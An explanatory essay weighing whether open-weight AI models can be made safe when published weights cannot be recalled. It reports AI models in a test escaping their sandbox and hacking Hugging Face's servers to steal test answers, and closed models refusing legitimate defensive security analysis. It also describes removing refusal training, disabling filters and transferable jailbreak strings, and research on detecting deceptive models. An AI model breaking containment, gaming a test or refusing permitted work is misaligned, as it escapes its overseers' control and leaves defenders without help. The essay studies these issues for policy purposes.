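# Can open-weight AI models be made safe when they can be inspected but not recalled?

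## What publishing a model's weights makes possible and what it makes impossible

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people use it through an app or an online service. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China publish the weights of many of their models, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon in the United States publish the weights of some of theirs. Publishing a model's weights affects safety both by letting outsiders examine and change the model as they like and by leaving the developer unable to recall it.

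### What the weights are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. A language model starts training with more or less random weights. The training program feeds it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting the next fragment of a word. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand or can tell what the model has learned by reading them.

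To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The software for this is widely available, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, a working model.

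Downloading a model's weights is easier than running the model. Moonshot put the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. The roughly 2.8 trillion weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, which adds that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running the model. For the previous version, Kimi K3, the software foundation Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's view that most people who have such a model cannot run it. Smaller open models fit on one server or one chip but are considerably less capable.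 Anyone with enough money can rent the hardware for a large model, so the hardware requirement keeps out hobbyists more than funded groups, and the developer has no control over who meets it.

Training can also continue after release. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually far less data than it took to build the model. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by training K3 further across hundreds of subject areas. Outsiders fine-tune models to adapt them to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes.

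Developers use the same technique for safety in refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge behind the refused answers remains in the weights, and further training can bring it out again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

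External filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user, and block those that look dangerous. Every request to a developer's own servers has to pass through them. Someone who runs a private copy can leave them out, which is why *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable in an open model.

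### From a monitored service to a published file

Several degrees of access lie between a secret model and a fully published one. The examples are those of Bengio and colleagues.

| Form of access | What an outsider can see and do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only (Google's Flamingo) | Read whatever the developer writes about the model | Everything |
| App or website (Midjourney v7) | Enter requests and see the results | Filter and log requests, ban users, change the model or switch it off |
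| Programming interface, or API (Claude 4) | Send requests from other software and build products on them | All of the above, though other companies now stand between it and some users |
| Hosted fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Submit training data and use the altered model, without seeing its weights | All of the above, and also screen the training data and delete the altered model |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Read the weights, watch the model's internal activity, run it unobserved, alter it and pass it on | Publish a newer version, ask websites to stop offering the old one, try to enforce a licence |
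| Weights, data and code, with restrictions on use (BLOOM) | Also study what the model learned from, and repeat the training | The same as with open weights |
| Fully open, with no restrictions on use | The same, for any purpose | Publish a newer version and ask people to adopt it |

In the first four rows, an outsider has at most black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs. Open weights give researchers white-box access, which lets them follow what happens inside the model as it works. Hosted fine-tuning is an awkward case because outsiders can use it to undo a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues point out that several research teams have done so. But the developer of a hosted model can at least look at the training data and close the account.

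In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) treats the point where the weights become downloadable as the critical threshold, and takes from earlier work a list of five things that change there. Users gain wider access, more freedom to customise, and the ability to run and adapt the model locally. The developer loses the ability to withdraw access and the ability to monitor and moderate use. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Until it published the weights, the company could have repaired the model or shut it down for everyone.

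An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open, although people often call both kinds "open source." *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that a user who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what went into it. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

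Licences do not replace the lost controls. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, with conditions that concern money and branding. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year, for example, needs an agreement with Moonshot. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used them. A developer can sue someone who breaks its licence if it can find them and a court will hear the case.

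### Taking a model back

A developer can withdraw a closed model but not one whose weights it has published, as two OpenAI releases show. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who compare the two cases, counted more than 3 million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face alone. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have released a corrected version and asked websites to remove the faulty one, but it could not have replaced or deleted the copies on other people's machines or in other companies' products.

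Hosting sites can make a withdrawn model harder to find, which is a significant barrier for casual users. Bengio and colleagues expect determined users to find a copy that somebody has stored or uploaded elsewhere. Repairs may not reach every copy either, because each holder of an open model decides whether to install them.

A closed developer can revert a model, but it can also respond to misuse in more targeted ways. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. Anthropic could do this only because it could see how people were using the models, whereas the developer of an open model would probably not have known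 about the misuse.

Even a closed model cannot be recalled once someone steals its weights, and the thief would have them without any filters. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

A model's abilities can be copied without its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which may be a rival's closed model. In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3 being unveiled, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. These are only accusations. A student may well be weaker than its teacher, but it keeps what it has learned even if the teacher's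 owner later withdraws the original. The difference between closed and open weights is therefore one of degree, though a large one, because a closed developer only risks losing control, through a crime or a rival's imitation, while an open developer gives it up on the day of release.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, much depends on what the developer can show before release. The developer can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where operators must persuade a regulator that a facility is safe before running it. A safety case for a language model might start from the claim that the model gives a novice no serious help in making a pathogen, break this into narrower claims, and support each with test results.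 For a closed model, the argument can rely partly on filters and monitoring, and the developer can revise it when something goes wrong. A safety case for an open-weight model has to cover use on any computer and every altered version someone might make, so tests of the original model alone establish little.

### How close open models stand to closed ones

These questions can't wait, because open models are now only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one capabilities index, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the whole field moves quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability.

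*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. For each open model, Raschka measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that allows comparison over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, led the American open models with 323 points and was 177 days behind. The lag has not narrowed steadily. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) trailed by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. Laboratories may also have had stronger private models, which would make the true lag longer.

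Open models lag somewhat further behind closed ones in cyber attack skills, which matter more for severe harm than general scores do. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding software flaws and breaking weak cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. In July, AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025. This estimate probably overstates the lag slightly, because AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance.

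AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap had grown.

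In the scores that IT之家 reprinted, Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work (65.7 per cent against 66.4). It is much further behind on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It scores 74.7 there, against 91 for Opus 5.5 and 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of that shortfall is deliberate. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from the training, and that without such measures the model would have solved 90.5 per cent of the problems on one cyber test, compared with 81 per cent for the published version.

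Public test results may make open models look too good. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with ones whose questions are private, and found that the public ones understated open models' lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two. The private results have their own bias, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may serve degraded versions. Even doubled, the lag would usually be less than a year. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare using the strongest closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

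The question is whether anyone can make an open-weight model safe enough against severe harm, chiefly biological attacks, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, when anyone can inspect it and nobody can recall it. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help safety because more people can find and fix flaws and defenders get tools to match the attackers'. Others hold that inspection cannot make up for an error that cannot be undone, so developers must not publish models with dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues argue that a developer should restrict access until it has credible evidence that the risks are under control, and may then publish the model.

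## The case that open models are safer because anyone can examine them

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July, is the most widely signed statement of this view. The signatories wanted to persuade American lawmakers not to restrict open models. Most of the letter concerns competition, cost and customers' freedom from any one supplier, and two paragraphs deal with safety.

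The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let a large community examine how models behave, find weaknesses, develop safeguards and improve the models. They also argue that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use. They hedge their largest claim, writing that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security."

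The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They don't think these risks justify a ban, and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is awkward for an irreversible release, since the weights would already be public by the time anyone demonstrated a harm. They discuss cyberattacks but never mention biological weapons.

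In June the Trump administration had already used export controls to block the distribution of two closed Anthropic models, after reports that users could bypass the cyber safeguards on one of them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). By late July it was weighing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, and lawmakers had proposed a mandatory "kill switch" for AI models (AsiaOne, 2026). A developer cannot build a reliable kill switch into weights that other people hold and can alter.

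Twenty-five companies and groups initially signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and that these three leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. The list grew quickly, and by 3 August Microsoft's page showed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX but still not Anthropic.

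Many of the signatories would profit if open models spread. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption would increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia, and Hugging Face built its business on hosting open models. These commercial interests don't make the safety claims false, but they do make the long list of signatures weak evidence for them. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and the letter doesn't clearly separate several of them.

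### What examination could add

The most familiar argument is that more examiners find more faults. A developer's own testers have limited time and tend to look for the problems they already expect. A hospital in Kenya might notice dangerous medical advice in Swahili that a developer in Beijing or San Francisco had not thought to test for. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect open release to bring in civil society groups, regulators, researchers and the developers who build on a model. They add that people can simulate attacks on an open model more realistically because they can use the same public tools as a real attacker. Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

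Outsiders can test closed models too, through the developer's service and on the developer's terms. But the filters that block dangerous requests also block many of the requests a safety tester needs to make. With an open model, nobody can refuse testers access or close their accounts.

The weakness of this argument is that people may not examine a model just because they can. Most people who download a popular model presumably want to use it rather than audit it. If someone does find a fault, someone still has to fix it, and the people who hold copies have to install the fix.

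Examination can also show whether a developer's claims are true. For example, Moonshot made claims about the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and anyone with the hardware and the test can check the score of the exact model it published. But nobody outside the company can check how much Moonshot's precautions lowered that score, because that would require the training data and a version made without the precautions, which Moonshot either did not build or did not release. Open weights are therefore much better for testing claims about what a model does than claims about how the developer made it. Only a fully open model would let outsiders test both.

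A third advantage is that nobody can silently change a model that someone else has downloaded. A bank can test the file, compute a short digital fingerprint of it, and confirm a year later that it is still running the weights it tested. A customer of a closed service has no such assurance. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones, on the same questions, fell from 84 per cent in the March 2023 version to 51 per cent in the June version. A closed service may also send different questions to different models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

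This assurance extends only to people who run the file themselves. A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company has to trust that company to serve the version it advertises. A model that stays the same also keeps its faults. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, OpenAI could restore the previous version for all of them, using the same power over everyone's model that advocates of open models consider a danger.

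The argument that most researchers would probably put first is that safety research needs real weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, requires access to the weights and internal activity, which an ordinary online service doesn't provide. Open models have allowed people outside the large companies to do this work, and three findings give an idea of its value:

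- Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended on one simple pattern in each model's internal activity. This taught developers that refusal training which looks thorough from outside can rest on something very narrow.
- Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a simple detector on the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers in their tests when they set it to flag 1 per cent of ordinary ones by mistake. Internal activity can thus give away dishonesty that a reader of the answer would miss, although the researchers did not consider the detector reliable enough to serve as a defence.
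- Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, studied why a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. In versions of an open Qwen model that they had trained on different bad data, they found a similar internal pattern behind the misbehaviour, and suppressing it in one version or another reduced the misbehaviour. This gives developers something specific to look for.

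Anthropic and other closed developers do the same kind of research on their own models, so open weights mainly let more people do it and check it. People disagree about whether this leads to better safeguards. In response to the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true", CBS News reported. Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, but it deserves to be taken seriously because a deception detector protects people only if someone runs it. The developer of a closed model can install one on its servers, where users cannot remove it, but a malicious user with a private copy of an open model can leave it out. Much of what researchers learn from open weights may therefore do the most good in closed models.

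The remaining argument is that closed models can fail where no outsider can see. The best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) was testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on a set of hacking problems. It had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block such work, to measure their full ability. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test.

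The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI contacted the company that day without knowing either. OpenAI found signs of the escape on its own systems on 19 July. It made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI therefore did not know that it was responsible until a week after the attack ended. The public might have waited much longer to find out if the victim had been unable to detect the intrusion or unwilling to announce it.

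This is a strong case for letting outsiders watch what AI companies do, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because the failure happened during private testing and involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Companies that publish their models also test them privately first, and outsiders would be just as unable to see an accident at that stage. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. OpenAI also brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, without making the models public.

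### How Hugging Face came to rely on GLM-5.2

Supporters of open models drew a different lesson from the same attack. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, had detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team started with leading closed models. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Later in July, Hugging Face revealed that the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

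The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. Because they ran the model on Hugging Face's own servers, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 for analysis, though some headlines credited the model with stopping the attack. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that during an incident a security team can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get the team's account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. On X he went further, calling for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions". The company's official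 disclosure is more careful and states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

CNA's interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, thought that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage, and that this would get worse as open models improve. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, argued that American companies should keep their safeguards but give different users different levels of access. OpenAI already had a programme for this, called trusted access, and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. Such programmes carry their own risk, because attackers in recent breaches have tricked closed models by claiming to do defensive work.

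Trusted access could have solved the problem of refusals if Hugging Face had had it before 9 July, but the data would still have left the company. Defenders would also still need the provider's approval, which some companies may not get because of their size or location. The episode therefore supports the letter's claim that defenders need open models, though it is a single case, told mainly by a company whose business depends on open models. OpenAI confirms the central fact that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' teams made contact.

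The episode has little to do with examination, however. Nobody at Hugging Face needed to look inside GLM-5.2 or find a fault in it. The team needed a capable model that would do the work and that no provider could withhold. Attackers value the same qualities, so one successful defence does not show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. The episode is not an example of attackers using open models either, because the attack used closed models whose own developer had turned down their safeguards. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not yet know whether the attacker had used an open model or a closed one with its safeguards defeated.

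### What open-source software can and cannot teach

The letter's signatories rely heavily on the example of open-source software, which runs most of the internet. They say it showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The programmer Eric S. Raymond gave this idea its best-known form in his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond meant that if enough people read and test a program, someone will notice each fault quickly and someone will find the repair obvious.

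Two cases show how far this argument holds. OpenSSL is free software that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. A version released in March 2012 failed to check the length of a certain message, which let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory that might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty code was public for two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw. They disclosed it in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. Hardly anyone had examined the code, even though it was open to all and protected a vast amount of commerce. Only a handful of people maintained OpenSSL, and it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations.

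Once people knew about Heartbleed, they repaired it quickly. Durumeric, Li and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that the flaw initially affected between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web. Two days after disclosure, 11 per cent were still vulnerable. The fix was a few lines of code that any competent programmer could read and confirm.

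The second case was deliberate sabotage. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and gained the trust of its overworked maintainer. In early 2024 this person put a backdoor into two releases. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the bad versions had reached most of the stable systems that businesses use.

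Supporters of openness can fairly say that Freund, who had no role in the project, could take the software apart and find the cause. But he started looking because of a slow login, and he might have missed a more carefully written backdoor. Where the code was hidden matters even more for AI. Jia Tan kept the harmful code out of the source that reviewers would normally read, and put it in files that looked like compressed test data, along with a build script that appeared only in the packaged release. Reviewers missed it because people could not easily read that part of the release.

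Nearly everything that matters in an open-weight model is in its weights, which are billions of numbers. People write source code for other people to follow as well as for machines, but a reviewer can't point to a line in the weights that contains a dangerous ability or a backdoor. An open-weight model is closer to a finished program supplied without its source code, because people can run, probe and modify it but can't follow how its makers built it.

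Repairs to software are also easier to verify than repairs to a model. A programmer could fix Heartbleed by adding the missing check, and others could confirm that the new code worked. Developers fix a model mostly by training it further, which changes many weights at once and may create new faults. Outsiders can only test the new version, and their tests may miss some of those faults.

A deeper difference is that software users usually want the fix. Heartbleed put the people who ran OpenSSL at risk, along with their customers, so the people running it had good reason to install the corrected version. The same is true of some faults in AI models. A company whose AI agent breaks into other companies' systems while doing routine work will want a version that doesn't, and a hospital will want a model that gets doses right. For such faults the comparison with software is reasonable, and having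 many people examine open models should make them safer, provided someone produces a repair and tells users about it.

This argument fails when the fault is that the model will help someone commit a crime, because the harm falls on other people while the person running the model benefits. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will not install a version that refuses to give it, and a public report of the fault would tell that person which version to keep.

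## The case that a dangerous model must not be published because it cannot be recalled

A malicious user will keep the unrepaired version of an open-weight model, so the developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publishing the weights. Some researchers and companies conclude that a developer must keep a sufficiently dangerous model closed, at least until defences improve. Most of them object to dangerous abilities, not to openness itself.

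### What the objectors ask for

Dario Amodei set out his position in an Anthropic post on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry letter. Reports had suggested that American officials might stop US companies from using Chinese open models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated one, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought a ban would do nothing about misuse, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses and probably not terrorists or criminals.

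Amodei considers open models potentially riskier than closed ones, since developers can hardly safeguard or monitor them and can never withdraw them. He proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. "Alignment" here means whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. He argues that the tests should determine whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Amodei thinks it might, because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too.

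Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found Amodei's position ambiguous. Amodei supports open models that lack dangerous abilities, but Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Alexander thought Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. The same rule that permits nearly every open release today could soon forbid the most capable ones.

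In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that openness had brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, but that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They had in mind harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They thought a model might become safe to publish later, once society was more resilient and safeguards had improved. They also noted that a dangerous model need not be the most capable one of its time.

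In *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel accept that openness and safety are compatible, but say that until there are credible standards, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Both sides want most open models to remain available, so their disagreement is narrower than the public quarrel suggests. The industry letter's signatories would restrict a model in response to demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei and Seger and colleagues want the evidence before release, when it can still change the outcome.

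Anthropic has an obvious interest here because it sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes it as heading towards a stock-market flotation that might value it at a trillion dollars. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. That is a good reason to examine who would write the tests and what they would cost. Amodei has welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would reduce the burden but not remove it for Anthropic's closest open rivals. But the charge doesn't affect the argument from irreversibility, which Seger and colleagues at universities and research institutes made almost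 three years earlier.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publishing a model helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Seger and colleagues borrow questions from Shevlane and Dafoe for judging which group gains more: whether attackers could have got the same knowledge anyway, who can use it, how many extra people will work on defences, whether good repairs exist, and how hard it is to get the repairs to everyone who needs them.

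Disclosing flaws in ordinary software usually favours defenders, because attackers can often find the flaws without help and patches reach most users automatically. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the balance would shift towards attackers as AI models became more capable, because repairs to models are partial and slow to spread. They expected the balance to vary by model and by use.

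Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. The defence would take years even if everything went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines. Publishing the model would help attackers more than vaccine researchers, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders need factories, trials and hundreds of millions of doses. Amodei wants tests because this argument is about what a future model could do and isn't evidence that any published model can do it.

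Publishing a model also lets attackers use it without paying to train it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train the largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could then run on rented chips for about $4 an hour. Today's largest open models cost far more to run, but an attacker may need only a few useful answers. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that unskilled attackers, who might gain the most from AI, can download an open model anonymously.

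Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have.

### How much a delay is worth

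A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can publish the weights now, or it can first offer the model as a hosted service, watch what happens, and publish the weights later if it finds nothing alarming. A simple calculation gives the value of the delay.

Suppose the open model brings benefits worth *b* a year. During a monitored trial of *t* years, the benefit is smaller, *b′* a year, because some people need the weights and can't get them. With probability *p*, the model is dangerous and does harm *H* a year once public. If it is dangerous, the trial reveals this with probability *r*, and the developer then never publishes it. The calculation covers *T* years.

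Waiting costs (*b* − *b′*) × *t*, whether the model is dangerous or not. It pays off only if the model is dangerous and the trial reveals the danger, which has a probability of *r* × *p*. In that case the world escapes the harm for the remaining *T* − *t* years but also goes without the benefits, a net saving of (*H* − *b*) × (*T* − *t*). Waiting is therefore the better choice when

*r* × *p* × (*H* − *b*) × (*T* − *t*) > (*b* − *b′*) × *t*.

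Nobody knows these quantities for a real model, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the horizon is ten years and the trial lasts one (*T* = 10, *t* = 1). The open model brings 1 unit of benefit a year and the hosted one 0.6. A dangerous model does 50 units of harm a year, and the trial always reveals the danger (*r* = 1). Waiting then loses 0.4 units of benefit, but if the model is dangerous, it prevents 49 × 9 = 441 units of net harm. The expected loss and gain are equal when *p* is 0.4 ÷ 441, or about 0.09 per cent. Under these assumptions the developer should wait if it thinks there is more than about one chance in 1,100 that the model is dangerous.

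A developer that has to publish now or never should publish whenever the benefit exceeds the expected harm, which on the same numbers means whenever *p* is below 2 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a developer that can wait should still hold it back for a year. The condition for waiting slightly understates the case for it, because it ignores any harm that the trial prevents during the trial year. If a monitored model did no harm in that year, the break-even value of *p* would fall to about 0.08 per cent.

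This argument depends on the release being permanent. A developer that could recall a model might publish it at once, watch for harm and withdraw it after a year if it found any. It would learn about as much as it would by waiting, and lose none of the benefits of release.

Economists worked out the principle for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a natural area that someone could develop now or later but could never restore. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates their model with two periods. The owner knows what development is worth, but won't find out until the second period whether preserving the area is worth a little or a lot. An owner who ignores the chance to learn develops the land if that looks better on average. An owner who considers it develops early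 only if the gain from doing so also exceeds the expected loss in the case where the owner would later want the land back. Graham-Tomasi likens this extra requirement to a tax on development. Economists call the value of what one learns by postponing an irreversible act quasi-option value. The OECD notes that it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn occur together.

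The assumption that there will be an opportunity to learn is the doubtful one for AI. If a trial can't reveal a mistake, the prospect of learning should not affect the decision, as Graham-Tomasi says of the land case. Some of the other assumptions matter nearly as much, as these variations on the example show.

| Change to the example | Chance of danger above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
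| The trial lasts three months and reveals just as much (*t* = 0.25) | 0.02% |
| The trial reveals danger in only one dangerous model out of ten (*r* = 0.1) | 0.9% |
| Another developer will publish an equally capable model in two years anyway (*T* = 2) | 0.8% |
| Models already public make nine-tenths of the harm possible (*H* = 5) | 1.1% |
| Models already public make all of the harm possible (*H* = 0) | Waiting is never better |

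There are good reasons to fear that *r* is low. A hosted trial shows what customers do through the service, with filters running and staff watching. It doesn't show what a skilled team could do with a private copy after removing the safeguards, unless the developer tries this itself. Serious attackers may also wait until the weights are released. And people may later find ways to get much more out of the same weights than anyone did during the trial.

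The last two rows of the table concern marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. In these rows, the new model is assumed to still bring its full benefit, for instance because it is cheaper or works better in Swahili. If its added benefit shrank in the same proportion as its added harm, the break-even would not change, but the choice to publish or withhold the model would matter less.

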